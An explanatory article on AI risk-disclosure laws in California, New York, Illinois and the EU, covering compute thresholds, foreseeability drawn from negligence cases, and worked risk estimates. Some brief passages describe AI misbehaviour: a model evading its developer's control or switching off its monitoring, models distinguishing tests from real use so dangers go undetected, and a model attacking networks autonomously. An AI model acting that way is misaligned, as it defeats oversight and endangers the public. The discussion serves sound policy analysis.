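# What AI developers should disclose about foreseeable risks, what it costs, and which harms they cannot prevent

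## Who must disclose AI risks, and under which rules

AI risk disclosure means stating in advance what serious harm an AI model could cause and what its maker does to prevent it. Companies began doing this voluntarily. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have since made parts of it compulsory for the companies that build the largest models.

A developer is the company that trains a model. During training, the developer runs large amounts of text, images and other data through the model, slightly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, with each example until it can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. A deployer is a business or public body that uses the finished model in its own product or work, such as a bank that runs its customer chat on a rented model. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose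 models of its day, though the state laws define it by a count of computing operations instead. A safeguard is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. For example, developers train models to refuse requests for help with a weapon, filter what goes in and out, restrict who gets access, and guard the servers that hold the weights.

Engineers at a bank that uses an AI model see the answers it gives them. The developer's staff know much more because they chose the training data, can test the model before it is taught to refuse, and can look for misuse across all their customers. They also use new models inside the company before any customer does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It offers three measurements: how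 much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. No outsider could work these out from using the product. As long as publication is voluntary, the company decides how much of this information to release.

### From voluntary documents to law

OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's tests, limits and safeguards, alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stronger safeguards if its models reached stated levels of dangerous capability. By May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own frameworks. That month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul each promised to write one, but nobody could enforce this promise or the earlier ones.

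California's first attempt to change that failed. The legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care against critical harms, and it would have let the state's Attorney General sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics to propose rules better grounded in evidence.

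The California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025 uses the slogan "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the policy, explains the reasoning. Policymakers face an evidence dilemma because acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The disclosures also provide evidence for writing better rules later.

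Senator Scott Wiener built the idea into a new bill, SB 53. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the amended bill as the country's first transparency requirement of its kind for the largest AI companies. The bill became law on 29 September 2025. In its opening findings, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

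The law does not set a standard of safety. Each large developer sets its own danger thresholds, describes its own safeguards, and faces a fine if it breaks its own framework. A company with a vague framework therefore has less to breach than a company with an exacting one. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Newsom's administration now wants to go further, though its proposals are not yet law. Its November 2026 recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and give the state power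 to order an emergency shutdown.

### What the four regimes require

The central term in all three state laws is "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The EU AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

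In the table below, the California column follows the statute. The New York column follows DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as amended in March 2026. The Illinois column draws on the engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed in July, and on the comparison of all three state laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The European column combines the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025 that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply.

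| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); further duties for "large" ones (revenue above $500 million) | Same tests, for developers whose models are available in New York | Same tests | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
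| What the developer publishes | A transparency report with each new frontier model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and a frontier AI framework | Same as California | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form; from 2028 also a redacted audit report | A summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model report where systemic risk makes that necessary |
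| What goes only to the authorities | Reports of critical safety incidents; from large developers, summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same; large developers also register owners and contacts | Same; large developers also register owners and contacts | Notice that a model has crossed the threshold; full safety framework and model report; serious incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failures to register | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failures to register | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

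Four terms from the table recur below. A frontier AI framework is a developer's company-wide account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A transparency report accompanies a single model, and the developer may publish it as part of a system card. A critical safety incident is an event that the state laws require a developer to report, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. Internal use means the developer's own use of a model, including one nobody outside the company has seen.

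Some of the most sensitive material stays confidential. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and Illinois does much the same. The public instead gets an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incidents. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe the nature of the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years.

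Illinois's AI safety law requires transparency reports and incident reports from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, because the bill's text gives a 2028 date only to the framework and audit provisions. Law firms' summaries of these dates are incomplete. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' chart list state registration and whistleblower protection for 2027, and the framework and audit for 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), also dates the framework and audit to 2028. These summaries could lead a reader to think that transparency and incident reports are not required until 2028 either. A large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework for the first year. This should matter little in practice, since any company of that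 size that falls under California's law must already have one.

The penalties differ in scale more than the duties do. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The European ceiling for the larger company would be $600 million. California's and Illinois's main penalty clauses also name only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but neither clause sets a fine if they don't.

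### Which companies the thresholds cover

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication, and 10^26 of them is a hundred million billion billion. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a model's main training run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. Take a model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens of text:

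6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

That falls just short of the American threshold. But the state laws also count the computation used for fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on these, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

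Revenue then determines whether a frontier developer counts as large. A start-up that trains that model and had $80 million in revenue last year is a frontier developer, but not a large one. Its transparency report must contain seven items, such as a contact route, the supported languages and the intended uses, none of which is an assessment of catastrophic risk. If a conglomerate with $30 billion in revenue controls the start-up, the start-up must then provide the framework, the risk summaries and the quarterly filings, because the test adds up the revenue of all affiliates. A third company, with $10 billion in revenue and a best model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations, has no obligations under the state laws, although its model is at five times the European threshold.

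Most businesses that use AI fall outside the state laws. DWT notes in its New York analysis that a company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. The position of a company that adapts a bought model is less clear, but California's definition is based on the computing power that "the person has used", and modest fine-tuning takes far less than 10^26 operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead treat a company as a provider once it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

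California's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so a company can qualify months before it has anything to sell. Large developer status depends on revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer in January 2027.

The number of companies covered is uncertain. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Code assumed that its safety chapter would concern 5 to 15 providers worldwide. The number of models is likely to grow much faster. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Even spread across 15 providers, that would be about 7 to 20 models each, and some would surely come from newcomers well behind the leaders. Epoch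 AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes from its own projections that regulators who rely on a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

The opposite failure has begun to appear in the United States. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Algorithms have improved enough that a developer can reach the frontier with less computing power than the legislators assumed.

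Anthropic's count appears to match the statutory one. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. The match is less certain for a release built on an older model, because the state laws also count the older model's training. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates such figures from public clues, thinks it likely that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue training existing models to make new releases.

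This does not exempt Anthropic from the laws. Nesov notes that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. One model above the 10^26 threshold is enough to make its maker a frontier developer. But the disclosure duties apply to each frontier model individually. California requires a transparency report when a developer releases a frontier model, a framework that applies to its frontier models, and incident reports about them. For models below 10^26, it only encourages incident reports. A Claude model below the threshold could therefore be among the most capable in the world and be released without any report required by California law. Newsom gave much the same reason for vetoing SB 1047, and the law he signed a year later uses the same 10^26 threshold.

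The European threshold works better because it is a tenth of the American one. A model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations is well below the American threshold but three times above the European one. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature has to make any change.

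The department will not easily find a replacement for the operation count. Under the statute, it should prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. An operation count meets the first two criteria, since engineers plan a training run around it, but outsiders have trouble verifying it. Kaplan writes that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, and Nesov had put the initial training of one line of Claude models at 3 × 10^26 operations before concluding that several of them probably fell below 10^26. Kaplan examines a different measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after its main training run. It reflects algorithmic progress, which an operation count misses, but it ignores reinforcement learning, which the statutes count, and Kaplan lists three drawbacks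 to using it as a limit. California's law uses compute as the only test of whether a model is covered. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended a more modest role for compute, as a first filter that marks models for closer scrutiny, and said regulators should update it and add other measures as the technology changes.

### Where federal policy stands

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. The first was a June 2026 executive order that, according to Latham & Watkins, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) Voluntary commitments carry no penalty like the one Illinois can impose, from 2028,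 on a large developer that skips its audit.

The same administration issued an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding one, called preemption, takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law already displaces it.

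Congress has not acted. The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would set up a federal framework and, for three years, preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced it, and a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. California's legislators opened their own session with more AI bills, some of which could conflict with the draft.

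SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. Currently, no federal statute displaces the state laws. A large developer that releases a frontier model nationwide in January 2027 will owe a transparency report under all three, and DWT already describes them as a de facto national standard.

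## Deciding which risks are foreseeable

Staff deciding what to include in a risk disclosure need to answer three separate questions, which people often confuse. Can someone imagine the harm? Does today's evidence give a competent developer reason to expect that it might happen? Is it large enough, and of the right kind, for the law to cover it? Anyone can imagine a chatbot starting a war, but that is no evidence that one will. There is much more reason to expect that a chatbot will deepen a user's depression, but one person's illness is far below the state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

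A risk is foreseeable if a competent developer could anticipate the harm from the evidence available at the time. California and New York use the word "foreseeable" in their AI laws without defining it. Judges have argued over its meaning for more than a century in negligence cases, in which people sue over harm caused by carelessness. Negligence law is therefore the obvious place to start, though a court might read the AI statutes differently.

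### What foreseeability means in negligence law

In October 1951, workers on the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil spread to a wharf where a company called Morts Dock was refitting another vessel. The works manager stopped the welding, asked the manager of the nearby oil company whether it was safe to continue, and then let the work resume. Two days after the spill, molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned.

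The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably be expected to have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Under an earlier English rule they were still liable for the fire, because a careless party had to pay for every direct consequence. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961). It held that a defendant is liable in negligence only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The oil had also fouled Morts Dock's slipways, which was foreseeable, but that did not make the charterers liable for the fire, because the test applies to each kind of damage separately.

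In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords made it much harder for defendants to avoid liability by describing the damage very narrowly. Workmen had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning a boy. The defenders were liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Lord Pearce reasoned that accidents happen in too many ways for the law to demand much precision about what was foreseeable.

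California's courts take a similar view. In *Kesner v. Superior Court of Alameda County* (2016), the Supreme Court of California considered claims against companies whose workers had allegedly carried asbestos dust home on their clothes in the 1970s. The plaintiffs were a man with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, and the children of a woman who had died of it. The companies argued that scientists had not yet agreed on the danger to households, but the court did not require agreement. A 1965 study had already documented deaths among people whose only exposure was living with an asbestos worker, and federal rules of 1972 required separate lockers and sealed laundry bags. A harm is foreseeable if it is likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take account of it, even if it is less likely than not. Only its general character has to be predictable.

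Under *Kesner*, a company's duty of care can also extend to dangers that arise from the foreseeable conduct of third parties, such as a worker going home in dusty overalls. By the same reasoning, a developer could not dismiss a risk merely because a criminal would have to misuse the model first. However, the court limited the duty to members of the worker's household, and it did not decide whether the companies had been careless.

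### How the AI laws use the idea

California's definition of catastrophic risk sets two conditions besides its list of dangerous conduct. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm, according to the text in AGORA. A contribution can be material without being the main cause. If a terrorist used a model to solve one difficult step in making a weapon, the model's help could count even if the terrorist did most of the work.

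The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The word "reasonably" probably adds little, since negligence courts already ask what a reasonable person would foresee. Which risks a company may leave out matters more. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires every signatory to analyse four risks, however unlikely it thinks they are: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must decide for itself whether other risks qualify as systemic.

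New York began with a narrower test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted harm inflicted by an intervening human against a developer only under three conditions. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. And better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. (The comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reverses this last condition, describing it as harm that could *not* have been reasonably prevented.)

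It is hard to say how much narrower this would have been. Suppose a developer puts the chance that someone will use its model in a deadly attack at 3%. Under *Kesner*, that could easily be foreseeable, but few people would call it probable. But judges have used "probable" loosely. The Privy Council treated "probable" and "reasonably foreseeable" consequences as largely the same.

The courts will not have to settle the point for this bill, because the legislature agreed to change it after Governor Kathy Hochul complained, as DWT reports, that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the old text and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The new text has a broader test of which risks count, but it drops the original bill's stronger duty, which would have banned large developers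 from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### From a list of harms to an estimate

The American laws let developers choose how to assess risks. The EU Code is much more detailed, so it is a useful guide even for companies that have not signed it. Its second commitment covers identifying risks and its third covers analysing them.

A hypothetical AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue has trained a model above every compute threshold. In testing, the model is unusually good at hacking. Given a copy of a mid-sized company's network, it finds flaws nobody knew about and gets from one employee's email account to the main server without help. The developer wants to sell access to the model in California, New York and Europe.

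**Listing the possible harms.** The first list should include more harms than the final one. The Code starts from the AI Act's five broad types of harm and gives examples, including major accidents, damage to infrastructure, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power. Staff then look for features of the model that could produce each harm. These include its capabilities, its tendencies (such as deceiving users) and the conditions of its release, such as which tools it can use and how many people will have access. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The four compulsory risks stay on the list whether or not they meet these criteria.

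**Each risk needs a scenario.** "Cyberattack" is too vague to test or quantify. A usable scenario names who acts, what the model does, what stands in the way and who gets hurt. For example, a criminal group opens an account with stolen identity papers and directs the model to attack a payroll software company. The model gets into the company's network and tampers with an update, which thousands of employers then install. The Code lets signatories decide how many scenarios they need and how detailed to make them.

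A developer can gather some evidence of risk without testing its own model. The European Commission lists literature reviews, incident databases, comparisons with other models on the market, forecasts, and interviews with experts and lay people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyber operations. The hypothetical company cannot reasonably treat misuse as speculation after reading that. Other evidence has to come from testing the model. Besides standard tests, the Code requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Another method is a human uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help.

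**Estimate probability and severity.** The Code accepts anything from a label such as "moderate" to a probability distribution. Breaking a scenario into steps makes the guesses easier to examine. Suppose the company's experts give these ranges for the year after release, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries this kind of attack with the model | 30% | 80% |
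| It gets past the safeguards | 10% | 40% |
| The model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight | 20% | 60% |
| The damage exceeds $1 billion in one incident | 1% | 10% |

Multiplying each column gives the ends of the range:

Low: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000

High: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0192, or about 1 in 52

The high estimate is 320 times the low one, which a single figure would have hidden. The table also shows that the experts' estimates differ most for the last step, by a factor of ten, so further research would help most there. They could narrow that range by studying how far past attacks of this kind spread and what they cost.

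The calculation is worth repeating without the safeguards. Leaving out the second step raises the range to between 0.06% and 4.8% if the other numbers stay the same. The Code requires signatories to compare the risk with safeguards against the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. A company that records only the lower figure may forget how much its confidence depends on filters that someone could learn to get around.

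**Developers should record why they kept or dropped each risk.** The Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment but does not specify a format. A useful entry gives the date, the evidence, who made the decision and what would prompt a review. For example, the hypothetical company might drop the risk of sabotage to factory machinery because its model has no connection to industrial equipment. It should then record that it will review the decision if a customer asks to connect the model to such equipment.

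### Forecasting the next level of danger

The Code requires companies to look ahead as well as assess a model at release. Signatories must divide most risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For each of these risks, they must then estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain the assumptions behind it.

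Suppose the hypothetical company defines tier 2 as breaking into an ordinary company's network unaided, which its new model can do, and tier 3 as doing the same to well-defended critical infrastructure. Its forecasters put the chance of a tier 3 model at 25% by the end of June 2027, 60% by the end of that year and 90% by the end of 2028. If the safeguards for tier 3 take nine months to build and work begins in January 2027, they will be ready around the end of September. By then, the chance that a tier 3 model exists will be between 25% and 60%. The company would have to build the safeguards faster or be prepared to hold the model back.

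California requires large developers to describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but not to forecast when their models will cross them. That is a significant omission, because safeguards take time to build. Others can also compare a forecast with what later happened. The Code partly draws on such comparisons. When companies judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been.

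### Exclusions and the dispute over marginal risk

Even a foreseeable disaster can fall outside the state laws. California excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion in property damage. Most important for risk assessment, the text in AGORA also excludes information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, amendments added several of these exemptions, including the one for public information, to address opponents' concerns.

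The public information exclusion covers only what a model tells people, so it does not help a developer whose model breaks into a network itself. It also does not clearly cover a model that gathers scattered facts from a hundred papers, puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes. Although each fact may be public, a user could not find them in a library in a substantially similar form.

This exclusion rests on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. The case for measuring risk this way is strong. If a model repeats an encyclopedia entry about a toxin, blocking the answer inconveniences students and doctors but doesn't stop a poisoner, who can read the encyclopedia. Without some baseline, every model that can answer chemistry questions would look dangerous, and developers would waste effort on harmless answers. An early New York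 State Senate draft of the state's bill took the same approach, holding developers responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if the developers' activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". The EU Code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

The objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task with the tools available today. Ten developers then release models one after another, each raising the chance by a quarter compared with the best tool already available. The first model raises it from 2% to 2.5%, and its developer truthfully reports a small marginal risk. So do the other nine. By the end, the chance is 2% × 1.25^10, or about 18.6%, which is more than nine times the original,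 even though no single release looked alarming. A moving baseline also means that when one company carelessly releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, every competitor's marginal risk falls.

California's wording avoids part of this problem. Because the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, a developer cannot excuse its model's answers by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But if someone posts the chatbot's answer on a public website, the developer could argue that the website is now such a source.

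Developers should measure a model's risk against two baselines. Comparing it with the risk from today's tools indicates whether withholding the model would protect anyone. Comparing it with the risk at a fixed date, such as the year before the first capable models appeared, shows how much the danger has grown in total. If developers disclose only the first comparison, their reports can be accurate every year and still miss a large increase over time.

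### Four candidate risks for one model

The hypothetical company now has to sort its list. The table gives the likely result for four of the candidates.

| Candidate risk | Evidence | Foreseeable? | California and New York definition | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model carries out a major cyberattack on its own | The company's own tests; real attacks involving AI | Yes | Inside, if one incident could pass the casualty or damage threshold | Compulsory |
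| The model helps someone make a biological weapon | Results from comparable models | Yes, unless good tests point the other way | Inside, if the help is expert-level and goes beyond public sources | Compulsory |
| A vulnerable user suffers emotional harm | Support logs from the company's previous model, in which users describe crises | Yes | Outside | Worth considering under public mental health; systemic only if it meets the other criteria |
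| The model fails in a way nobody has thought of | None yet | No | Outside, until evidence appears | Open-ended testing, monitoring and a safety margin |

A small change in the cyberattack scenario can take it outside the state definition, which covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal closely directs the model and the attack causes $5 billion in damage, the harm probably lies outside the definition, even though it is just as foreseeable. The EU Code has no such gap, since it covers any model that enables large-scale attacks. A company that sells in both markets should write a scenario for each definition.

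The company should test for the biological weapon risk before dropping it, even though skill at hacking is little evidence of skill in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those were general-purpose models too, so a competent developer would treat the results as a reason to test its own. If careful tests find nothing beyond textbook material, the public information exclusion may exempt the risk from the state laws, but the EU still requires the analysis.

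Emotional harm is the clearest example of a risk that is foreseeable and serious but still outside the statutes. Suppose a man in crisis talks to the model every night, it encourages his despair, and he kills himself. Only one person has died, and the model has not built a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes on its own or escaped anyone's control. Even if 60 users died this way over a year, their deaths would probably count as 60 separate incidents, none of which would meet the statutes' 50-person threshold. A developer can therefore correctly describe the risk as "not catastrophic" in a disclosure, but would be wrong to call it unforeseeable. The general duty of care that the court applied in *Kesner* has no such threshold.

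A company can misuse the category of unknown failures in two ways. It can warn that "the model may behave unexpectedly", but readers can't act on that, so the warning should not replace a real finding. It can also call a failure unknown too quickly, which it should not do. If a model switches off its monitoring by a trick no engineer had thought of, the trick is new, but a model getting around oversight is a familiar kind of harm, which California's law names in its rules on internal use. As in the case of the exploding lamp, the general character of the harm was foreseeable. A failure is like the burning oil in Sydney Harbour only if no evidence pointed to that kind of failure.

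### Where the assessment goes wrong

Warning signs look obvious once a harm has happened. As the Privy Council remarked, "After the event even a fool is wise." In Sydney, the works manager had stopped to ask about the oil and still concluded that his men could safely go on working. Dated records help a fair judge reconstruct what people knew at the time. They also help guard against dismissing a risk because nothing has happened yet. If a company correctly puts a risk at 2% a year, there is a 98% chance that nothing will happen in the first year, but its staff may then decide that they exaggerated.

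A developer may also avoid a test because it would rather not know the result. California's law requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its own framework, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. This gives a developer some reason to test less, since it would then have less bad news to report. Negligence law is a partial remedy, because a company can be liable for risks that a reasonable company should have known about. The asbestos companies could not rely on their own ignorance when studies and regulations were available. The remedy is much weaker when only the developer could have run the test, because nobody outside can show what it would have found. The EU Code addresses the problem more directly by requiring state-of-the-art testing.

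Finally, a developer may test its model, find nothing and conclude that the model is safe. How much a clean result proves depends on how often the test would catch a real danger. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The test finds the ability 60% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the ability is there is:

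(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 9%

The test has roughly halved the estimated probability that the model has the dangerous ability. A test that caught the ability 95% of the time would have reduced that probability to about 1%. The test may also catch the ability less often than the developer believes. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

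Developers should therefore disclose how likely the test was to find the problem, not just that it found none. When the harm would be grave, a developer may have to act before the evidence is complete. The Supreme Court of California recounts that in 1972, American regulators acknowledged conflicting evidence on safe levels of asbestos exposure but set limits based on the best evidence they had.

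## Writing the risk disclosure

The hypothetical company with the hacking-capable model now has a list of risks and a rough estimate for the most serious one, and must explain both to people who have never seen the model. California and New York require it to publish a framework and a transparency report. If it has signed the EU Code, it must also write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Readers can learn very little from these documents even if all three are accurate.

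### What each document must contain

California's law, as reproduced by AGORA, lists ten subjects for a framework. A large developer must describe how it approaches:

- national and international standards
- the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- safeguards
- the review before a release or extensive internal use
- outside assessors
- updates to the framework
- the security of unreleased weights
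- critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

The New York State Senate copied the list but added that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A company could still try to meet the thresholds requirement by promising to watch for "significant cyber capabilities".

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a much more exact threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it as a template for developers. A model crosses the cyber threshold when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before selling access, it must verify the identity of customers who want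 the advanced hacking abilities. An outsider could test a model against that threshold and ask whether the company kept its promises. METR warns that the template may not reduce risk to an acceptable level.

California requires only seven items in a smaller frontier developer's transparency report. A start-up could comply by giving its website and an email address and stating that it released the model on 3 March 2027, that the model supports English and Spanish, produces text and is intended for software development, and that customers may not use it to break the law. If the model could break into a company's network, none of these items would warn anyone. California encourages developers to disclose more but does not require it.

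A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The European Commission asks signatories of the Code for far more. The table compares the rules for eight things a reader needs to know about each serious risk. Items marked "not required" in the American column are good practice only.

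| Item | California and New York, large developers | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario | Not required | Required, as part of the results of risk modelling |
| Tests and results | Summary required | All relevant results, how staff ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each |
| How hard testers tried to draw out the ability | Not required | Required |
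| Safeguards, and evidence that they work | Framework must describe the approach; no evidence required | All safeguards, how they meet the Code's standards, and their limitations |
| Residual risk, meaning what remains after safeguards | Not required as a separate item | Estimates, a comparison with the model's full abilities, and a justification for accepting the risk |
| Uncertainty | Not required | Uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and the safety margin |
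| Outside checks | The extent of evaluators' involvement | Their reports where available, or reasons for not using any |
| What would change the decision | Not required for each model | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |

The European column describes what the AI Office receives. The public gets only a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. So no law guarantees that the public will learn how hard the testers tried or what would make the company withdraw its model.

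*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) names four areas in which the public lacks information: how developers acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. SB 53's transparency report summarizes the safety and security practices and the testing, but does not cover the other two areas.

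### Two disclosures for the same model

The company could write this about its hacking-capable model:

> Our experts tested the model extensively for cybersecurity risks before release, and we worked with outside partners. The model has several layers of safeguards. Some risk remains, but we judged it acceptable under our framework and will continue to monitor it.

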